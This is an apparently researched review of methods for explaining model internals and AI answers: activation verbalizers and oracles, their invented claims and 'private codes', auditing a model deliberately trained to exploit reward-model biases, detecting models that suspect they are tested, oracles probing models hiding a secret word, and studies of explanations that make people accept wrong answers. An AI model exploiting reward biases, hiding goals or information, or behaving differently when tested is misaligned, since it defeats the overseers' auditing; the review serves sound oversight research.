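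Another set of tests checked whether descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers flagged a transcript if the description at any of 50 randomly chosen positions referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. When they edited the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on every one.

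Finally, they gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden flaw. The model had been trained partly on false documents about supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and had learned to exploit those biases. With the verbalizer, the auditor could discover this root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits a state into many separate features, didn't help. But the verbalizer didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the individual biases, and explanations from a verbalizer trained on a later layer didn't mention the root cause.

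### False claims about the text

The same study found that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations.

Reconstruction quality was a weak test of whether an individual claim was true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for single passages were noisy. Repetition was a more useful sign. When the researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten positions of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They advise users to read for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

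Lek and colleagues measured the problem in four verbalizers that Anthropic has released for other companies' models. One judge read only the verbalizer's description and chose the text's real continuation from ten options. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

| Model under study | Correct continuation chosen | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
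| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One example shows how a description can be both informative and wrong. The text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. A verbalizer gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader of these descriptions would correctly learn that the text was revealing someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames sound a little like Grizzell.

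Some of the unsupported claims may be right about the model, for instance if they describe what it predicts will come next. But the figures are too high for this to provide much reassurance to someone relying on the details.

Better reconstruction did not make the explanations' claims more reliable in either of two studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained their own verbalizers for three models and found that an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

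### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited the released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B by measuring how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. Dingeto's score is

score = (similarity − chance) / (1 − chance)

where similarity compares the direction of the rebuilt state with that of the real one, and chance is the average similarity to unrelated states. The descriptions scored 0.84 out of a possible 1.

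Suppose a description mentions a court ruling in 2019. The audit changes the year, leaves everything else alone, and measures how far the score falls. Dingeto calls the claim "grounded" if the fall exceeds a threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded with a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% (about 32 claims) with 0.05, and 1.6% with 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. It detected a topic known to be present in the state only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real share would be closer to 7 or 8%, which is still small.

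The score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it mostly reflects the general subject. The state also seems to hold few details. A probe recovered specific facts from it with about 6% accuracy and the gist with about 18%, after correction for guessing. The verbalizer apparently added many details that the state didn't contain.

For the lender, a high score would suggest that the description is about the right sort of loan application. It would be poor evidence that the model had registered nine open accounts, because the score might hardly change if the number in the description were three.

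Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose each time, but the audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a claim.

### Private codes

Dingeto also built a setting in which the truth is known exactly. Small models read stories and marketplace scenes made from templates with slots for details, so the experimenter knows the value of every slot and whether the model has read that far yet.

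In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction depended on. For example, if a scene gives the seller's city before the price, the verbalizer could write "the price is ten coins" for sellers from one city and "the price is twenty coins" for sellers from another, before the model has read any price. The reconstructor would learn to recover the city from the false price. One of the real codes did use a slot the model had not yet read. These codes resemble the encoding in which a selector passes on the answer through its choice of words, except that they consist of explicit false statements.

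To confirm that these were conventions between the two networks, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent evaluator that had no prior exposure to the pair's descriptions. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse evaluator. Another evaluator, trained on descriptions with different phrasing, gave nearly the same results.

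It is less clear whether the released tools contain such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect in a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B but didn't (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Rewriting a description while keeping its meaning typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way to the one produced from an unrelated description, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%.

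These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording. They could miss a code that depends on false content, because a paraphrase of "the price is ten coins" still gives the price as ten coins. Ruling out such a code requires an independent evaluator.

### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. The developer first chooses which content should be easy to read from the model's states. During training, simple linear predictors try to recover that content from a state, and their errors count against the model:

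total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

The predictors' targets, such as the true value of a slot or whether a given word appears in the text, come from outside the model. The predictors read the model's internal state directly, so there is no intermediate text in which a code could form.

In the template setting, new verbalizers trained on these models described the chosen content correctly nearly every time, and no codes appeared. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next word fell by about 0.1%.

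The results on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, were more mixed. With 64 chosen words, the loss rose by about 0.010 (roughly 1% in the same terms), which was within the margin of error. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 (about 13% to 18%). Newly trained probes reliably read the chosen content, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for an ordinary model.

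The probe is therefore the more useful product of RECAP. Dingeto used it to check the verbalizer's claims, and it ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then edited descriptions to include lies while avoiding about 87% of the drop in reconstruction score that the lies would otherwise have caused. On these descriptions, the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the probe without RECAP fell to 51%, or chance.

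RECAP has limitations beyond those shown in the loss figures. Someone has to choose the content before training, so it would not help an auditor looking for a hidden goal that nobody anticipated. It also cannot explain a model that is already in use, since the retrained model is a different one.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is the reconstruction objective. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description helps the reconstructor find the right state, but the reconstructor may not need the second part, which explains what the state does. Replacing that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words shifted the reconstruction.

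The argument applies even to a description that makes no false claims about the text. "Applicant with nine open accounts" could identify a state of the lender's model perfectly, but the loss doesn't measure whether that state caused the model to predict default.

Denamganaï tested a version of this claim by using the reconstructor to compare the original description of a state with rival descriptions. The original scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states. In a separate test, the description was matched to the correct state among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time. But when the rival differed from the original in a single claim, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%, the rate expected by chance.

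In one case, the rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright". False claims introduced by changes of this kind increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases, which kept every claim but altered more words, increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% figure has a serious weakness because the test assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that the text failed to support more than nine in ten claims by Anthropic's verbalizer for the same model. If the original claim was false, both versions were false, and even a perfect judge would do no better than chance. The tiny change in error is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on which version was true.

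The simplest defense of the method is that Anthropic doesn't treat the score as proof. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that each of Anthropic's case studies has support from another method, but they object that such support is hardest to find where it matters most. The researchers knew about the flaw in the auditing task because they had planted it, but nobody can look up whether a production model has a hidden goal.

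The editing experiments are a better reply, since changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the choice of number. But they point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and that the same edit would work in all three cases. Similarly, in the tests for suspicion, they point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would also change if the prompts were more realistic.

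*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the mapping from states to words has a compositional structure in word-analogy tests. Arbitrary labels would be unlikely to combine in this way, so the words seem to reflect how the states are organised. That makes it more likely that a description names the right concepts, but it doesn't establish what the model uses them for.

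Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested directly whether a verbalizer's description reveals what caused a model's error. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty exam questions with a square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the description whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also asked the question without the misleading square. Performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that an internal state may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

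Šekrst and Geld propose a check that takes few resources and uses the reconstructor for a task it does well. An auditor edits the part of a description about what the state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that part, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

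### Restating the input

A description can also be true but tell the reader nothing new. For example, the verbalizer might produce a description of the applicant's low income and nine open accounts, which the loan officer could have read in the file.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on two earlier kinds of verbalizer. The questions, such as which currency a country uses, came from previous studies. With Llama 3.1, the better verbalizer answered 64% correctly from the model's internal states, the same as the plain model did from the text alone. With Ministral, the text alone gave better results, at 68% compared with 61%. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the model's workings.

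They then taught a model facts about invented people and asked a verbalizer to report them from the model's states. When a person's country matched the stereotype for their name, the verbalizer named it correctly 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts so that stereotypes no longer helped, and to zero with entirely made-up names and attributes. In a reversed test, they taught the facts only to the verbalizer, not to the model. The verbalizer still reported them, reaching 45% accuracy on favourite foods.

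This raises a doubt about Anthropic's auditing task. The verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, which had trained on the false documents. When its explanations named the hidden motive, they may have come partly from what it had learned from those documents. The auditor would have found the right answer either way, because the two models shared the flaw. But a verbalizer could describe just as fluently something that it had learned and the audited model had not.

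The same problem affects activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a state and answer from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and compared them with oracles first trained only to reproduce the words just before the state. The oracles with this simpler preparation often did about as well.

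Better training questions can reduce the problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from the model's internal states in the first. They chose questions that would be hard to answer just by reading the first part. With this and other changes, the oracle's answers became less vague and contained fewer made-up details.

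Bazzani and Mossing found that verbalizers can reveal information a model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own states than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the clues there. The descriptions still showed that Qwen3-8B had picked up on clues it couldn't use when answering from the text.

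### Making the claims more accurate

One way to reduce false claims is to reward something other than the reconstructor's best single guess at the state. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual loss can give no credit for useful information. Suppose a state could point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out north and south. East and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than before and the description earns no extra reward.

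The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the real state and trains it to remove the noise. Knowing that the state isn't north or south now helps the reconstructor. On three models, Flow-NLA preserved much of the descriptions' usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. Its training still doesn't directly reward a true claim over a false one that is equally helpful.

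Bazzani and Mossing added such a reason. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model compared the claims with the text, rewarding verifiably true ones and penalizing verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. When they had applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is a safe way to avoid being wrong. They also found that as ordinary training continued, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or a method of solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

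*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) explicitly aims to restate the input. Its system, AVPO, first rebuilds the source text from an internal state, and a separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. Training rewards the rebuilt text for preserving the source's gist, details, names and numbers. AVPO beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on details, and it invented patients' names far less often in clinical summaries. But the rebuilt texts also became repetitive. In the version with the largest gain on gist, the share with heavy repetition rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

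Both of these rewards use a reference outside the model, so a private code can't satisfy either of them. But that reference is the input text, so the rewards can check only claims about what the model was reading. Neither would give credit for the claim that a state made the lender's model predict default, even if the claim were true.

For a model that already exists, an auditor can check whether repeated answers agree. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The word isn't in the oracle's input, so the oracle can only get it right by reading the model's internal state or by a lucky guess. When the oracle answered in its own words, the share of twenty answers that agreed was the best predictor of whether it was right. If the auditor could list the possible words,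 having the oracle score each one worked better. On the same kind of task, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%.

Unlike a majority-vote reward, this filter doesn't train the oracle, so it can't make a wrong answer more common, but it would still let through a mistake the oracle makes every time. Asking the oracle for its confidence was useless. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one, while agreement among the samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

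## Studies of whether people notice the model's errors

An auditor can ask an activation oracle the same question twenty times and compare the answers, but a loan officer usually gets one prediction and one explanation and has to decide whether to accept them. Researchers have tested how often people miss the model's errors.

The most useful experiments report readers' accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. If the model is usually right, average accuracy goes up and the explanation looks helpful.

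### Explanations that argue for the model's answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. The assisted groups saw a model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw highlighted phrases or written arguments supporting the answer. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate without these explanations and 88% accurate with them. But explanations raised accuracy when the model was right, and on beer reviews and LSAT questions they lowered it when the model was wrong. They didn't lower it on book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

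In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to check claims that other people had written to fool readers. When ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict, workers who saw it were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for workers without help. When it gave the wrong verdict, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

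Experiments with newer models mostly show the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant whose explanations came from GPT-4o. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked GPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct. Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the assistant was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when it was wrong. Accuracy was so low when the assistant was wrong partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

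Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation. Overall accuracy was similar, between 81% and 86%. But judging by how often people accepted answers, they caught about 74% of the errors with the whole article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. The researchers may have enlarged this effect by telling the third group that a different AI would check each answer, when they had actually asked that AI to justify the answer.

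*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) had 125 participants judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong. When another model argued for the answer, people accepted 74.0% of right answers, up from 60.4%, and 58.0% of wrong ones, up from 54.2%. The increase for wrong answers could easily be chance, since each group judged only about 100 of them.

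People accepted wrong answers about equally often with R1's own reasoning (54.0%) and without it (54.2%), so the figures don't support the paper's claim that the reasoning also made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The other model wrote its arguments after the fact and took no part in producing the answer, yet people rated them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

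The main counter-evidence is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 80 people answered LSAT questions after being given ChatGPT-5's answers, 60% of which were right. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, up from 62.5% without them, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy with explanations was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. Expert explanations from the 2020 LSAT experiment, which supported whichever option the model had chosen, helped less.

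Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and for overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles, where 27 people became more confident after reading or viewing an explanation, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Explanations may have helped more with LSAT questions because those questions contain everything needed to check an argument.

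The table compares readers' accuracy without and with an AI's explanation. The figures for Irons and colleagues are calculated from their averages.

| Study | Readers without the explanation had | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | The claim only | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | The model's answer | 67% → 78% | 22% → 17% |
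| Irons and colleagues | The answer and the full article | 91% → 98% | 74% → 40% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's answer | 60% → 74% | 46% → 42% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | The model's answer | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

### Arguments for and against

One possible remedy is to also show readers the case against the model's answer. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had originally got wrong. Accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right, because ChatGPT could also write convincing arguments for the wrong side. For example, it supported a false claim about a baseball manager by making up a higher place for him in the all-time rankings.

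Two-sided explanations raised readers' accuracy by 21 points on claims the model got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on claims it got right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims. If a lender's model were right 90% of the time and its loan officers responded in the same way, two-sided explanations would cause more mistakes than they prevented. They would be worth using only if accepting a wrong prediction cost the lender at least six times as much as rejecting a right one.

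Palod and colleagues report a better result for two-sided explanations, with people accepting 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. Two-sided explanations break even with one-sided arguments when the model's accuracy is about 64%, and the study fixed it at 50%. That setting favours any explanation that makes people more sceptical. It also makes the comparison hard to apply to a model that is usually right.

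The same caution applies to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate between two AIs, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong half the time.

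AI judges may not be good substitutes for people in such tests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave AI judges either correct or mistaken beliefs before a debate. The debate pushed each group further towards what it already believed. In one version, accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the judges with correct beliefs and fell by 9.1 points for those with mistaken beliefs.

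### Explanations that are cheap to check

Another approach is to give readers something they can check quickly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding links to sources without an explanation raised readers' accuracy from 67.2% to 73.4% when the assistant was right and from 21.8% to 31.8% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links cut accuracy when the assistant was wrong to 23.1%, removing most of that gain. Si and colleagues saw a similar drop. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, readers were right 54% of the time with Wikipedia passages alone and 43% with the passages and ChatGPT's explanation.

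People also have to use the sources. In the GPT-4o experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. This gap may be partly because careful people are more likely to open links.

Readers were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. One such explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the questions themselves could account for some of the difference. But *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn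 and Groh, 2024), which tested 1,192 people on news headlines, also found that people believed deceptive explanations less when the logic was invalid. Deceptive explanations were otherwise more persuasive than honest ones.

Readers may not look for flaws if they agree with the conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in an AI's reasoning about moral situations. Their 800 participants tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with the outcome, and a confident tone made them less likely to scrutinise it.

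Laying out reasoning in steps doesn't necessarily make it easy to check. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, rewrote a model's solutions to school maths problems as separate steps, each with the information needed to verify it. The 80 participants each judged two right and two wrong solutions. Those who saw the new format rated it more useful, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary reasoning, a difference that wasn't significant. Only 13 of the 37 people shown the new format recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 shown ordinary reasoning. The new solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the clearer layout.

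*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that an AI's hint fails when checking it takes more effort than answering without it. Hints worked well on questions about long texts when readers could quickly find the relevant passage once they knew what to look for. Hints worked less well when readers had already formed a strong opinion.

### Explanations that disclose what the answer rested on

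The explanations so far mostly gave reasons to accept an answer, whether or not the model had used those reasons. The explanation "Default, because of nine open accounts" instead gives the actual cause of the model's answer, which a reader can then judge.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) provides the clearest evidence that such disclosure matters. The researchers built a bail model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates. Law students had said it should do the opposite. The researchers then showed 41 of these students either the model or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

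| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large. Fidelity was nearly the same for all three surrogates, so the students could not tell from it that anything was wrong. As with the low-income rule, correlated features such as postcode can stand in for the real cause. In a follow-up, six more students could explore the model through several explanations, and only one student trusted the model.

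Race is an easy case because the students already knew it was a bad reason. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) addresses a harder one. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, and warned only some of them that it might rely on irrelevant signals. They conclude that explanations may not help people find a flaw they don't already suspect.

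A company can also remove an incriminating reason from an explanation. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered the highlights that showed which words had influenced a text classifier, and found that the altered highlights could fool people. They also prove that a counterfactual test can reveal an omitted feature, though the test requires access to more than one decision.

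People can't reliably tell from reading a model's reasoning which steps depended on which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from models' solutions to simple maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 graduates which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

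The test may exaggerate the problem, because some of these dependencies concern phrasing more than reasoning. In the paper's example, the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it changes the kind of sentence the model writes next. A reader who ignored that remark could still have understood the calculation.

None of these experiments used explanations trained to report what changed an answer, such as those of Hase and Potts, so they don't show whether such explanations would help people catch more errors.

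### Who took part

Most participants were paid volunteers who spent between fifteen minutes and an hour on unfamiliar material, with little at stake. Palod and colleagues paid an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment. A loan officer has more reason to be careful, but also more files to get through. Short experiments can't show whether, over several months, the officer would be more likely to learn where the model tends to fail or to stop checking because it is usually right.

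Some participants could also check the answers without help. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they said they already knew how to solve the problem, and 46.7% when they said they couldn't solve it. The first group was small, but the gap shows how easy it is to mistake a reader's own knowledge for a benefit of the explanation.

Professionals don't necessarily benefit more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, but the last increase wasn't significant. These figures are averages over all the scans, so they don't show whether the map helped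 the surgeons catch the AI's mistakes.

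## Tests against an answer known in advance

Researchers can test whether a heat map helps surgeons catch an AI's mistakes by using confirmed diagnoses to identify the scans the AI got wrong. But to test whether the map is faithful, they need to know what the AI relied on, and medical records don't contain that. Comparing the map with the AI's own outputs doesn't reveal this either. An independent evaluator such as EVAL-X, or the replacement reconstructor that Dingeto used, can expose a private code between two networks, but it can't show what caused an answer.

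Researchers can avoid this problem by testing an explainer on a model whose workings they already know, either because the model is simple enough to read or because they planted the cause of its behavior themselves.

### A model whose formula is known

Suppose a lender's model calculates risk by adding three terms. One depends on the number of open accounts, one on income, and one on loan size and late payments together. Anyone with the formula can work out how much each term added to a borrower's score, so the numbers an explainer gives the features can be checked against known answers.

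Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five explainers on additive models like this one. An explainer gives loan size and late payments separate numbers, while the model has only one number for the pair, so the researchers add the explainer's two numbers together before comparing. (An explainer that splits the credit between them badly can therefore still pass.)

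On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, errors grew with the number of features and joint terms. The researchers also fitted additive models to real data and measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the explainer's numbers are proportional to the true ones and 1 if the two sets are unrelated. For one type of additive model on credit-risk data, the error was 0.003 for SHAP and 0.949 for LIME, a popular method that fits a straight-line model around a single case. For neural networks with an additive structure, the error was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.193 for LIME.

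SHAP's near-perfect scores show little more than that the software calculates SHAP values correctly. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its function's output minus that function's average. LIME starts at a disadvantage because it approximates curves with straight lines.

An explainer's numbers also add up to a prediction of the model's output, so Carmichael and Scheirer could check whether the explainers that predicted best were the most faithful. The rank correlation between prediction and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on the data and the type of model. Each correlation is based on at most five explainers, so none is precise, but the low ones fit the earlier evidence that matching a model's outputs is different from describing the reasoning behind them.

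When a model follows a known formula, its explanations can be checked against an exact answer, but such models hardly need explaining. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude only that an explainer that fails on a simple additive model shouldn't inspire confidence on a complicated one. Success on the simple model shows much less. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests explainers in fully synthetic settings. It acknowledges that these may look primitive beside real data and recommends them for trying out methods before deployment.

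### A shortcut planted in the training data

Experimenters can study more realistic models by planting a clue in the training data, but then they have to make sure the model uses it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built images in which some features should matter more than others, and found that certain explainers gave too much credit to unimportant ones. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that a feature can correlate with the right answer without the model relying on it.

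To close that gap, they used photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels by coin toss, so nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. Then they altered every picture in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A model that does much better than 50% on new pictures must be using the alteration.

Of 100 such models trained on pairs of similar species, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. A correct map for those 70 should put nearly all its highlighting on the region where the alteration appears. SHAP did best of the five methods, putting 69% of its highlighting there on average, but the region covered about 40% of the picture, so random highlighting would have scored about 40%.

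The maps also revealed a watermark's influence more easily when the watermark was present than when its absence decided the answer. A lender's model that rejects applicants because a document is missing could pose the same problem, since there is nothing on the page to highlight.

In a variation, the original label survived with probability r, so the birds also carried some information. With r = 0.7 and a nearly perfect model, the planted clue adds 50 percentage points of accuracy if it comes before the bird and at least 30 if it comes after. Shapley's rule averages the two, which gives the clue at least 40 of the 50 available points, or 80% of the credit. In general, its share is at least 1.5 − r. SHAP is supposed to approximate this share, but its highlighting followed the expected trend only for watermarks and not for the other alterations.

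Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using these words. People often read attention weights as explanations, but these words received 8.6% of the model's attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

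Rationale models did much better, and most selected these words almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review matched the label and those in the other half didn't. Lei and colleagues' method then missed some useful articles and selected useless ones, so a reader would think both kinds had influenced the prediction.

Before anyone explains a real model, the researchers recommend a "dry run" in which they train a model that must use a known feature and check whether the explainer finds it. If the explainer misses the feature, that is a good reason to choose another, but finding it is weaker evidence that the explainer works, because the person running the test knows what to look for.

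### When the tester doesn't suspect the shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* addresses that problem. Besides the study of human readers, it reports tests of models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect knee arthritis or recognise dog breeds. The researchers added a spurious clue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the clue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as ignoring the clue if it moved fewer than 10%.

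They then showed images with the tag to both kinds of model and compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps look identical.

| Highlighting method | Images | Model relied on the tag | Model ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation | Hand X-rays | 0.81 | 0.61 |
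| Guided backpropagation | Dogs | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and in one row slightly more, so the left-hand scores alone don't show that these methods are useful. The maps may have highlighted the tag because it is a sharp, high-contrast object. Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

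A practitioner who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it. On such images, the maps from the flawed and sound models often differed considerably, with similarities below 0.45 for three of the four methods. The paper concludes that the maps still don't reveal the problem. In practice, that seems right to me only if the practitioner has no sound model for comparison, which is usually the case.

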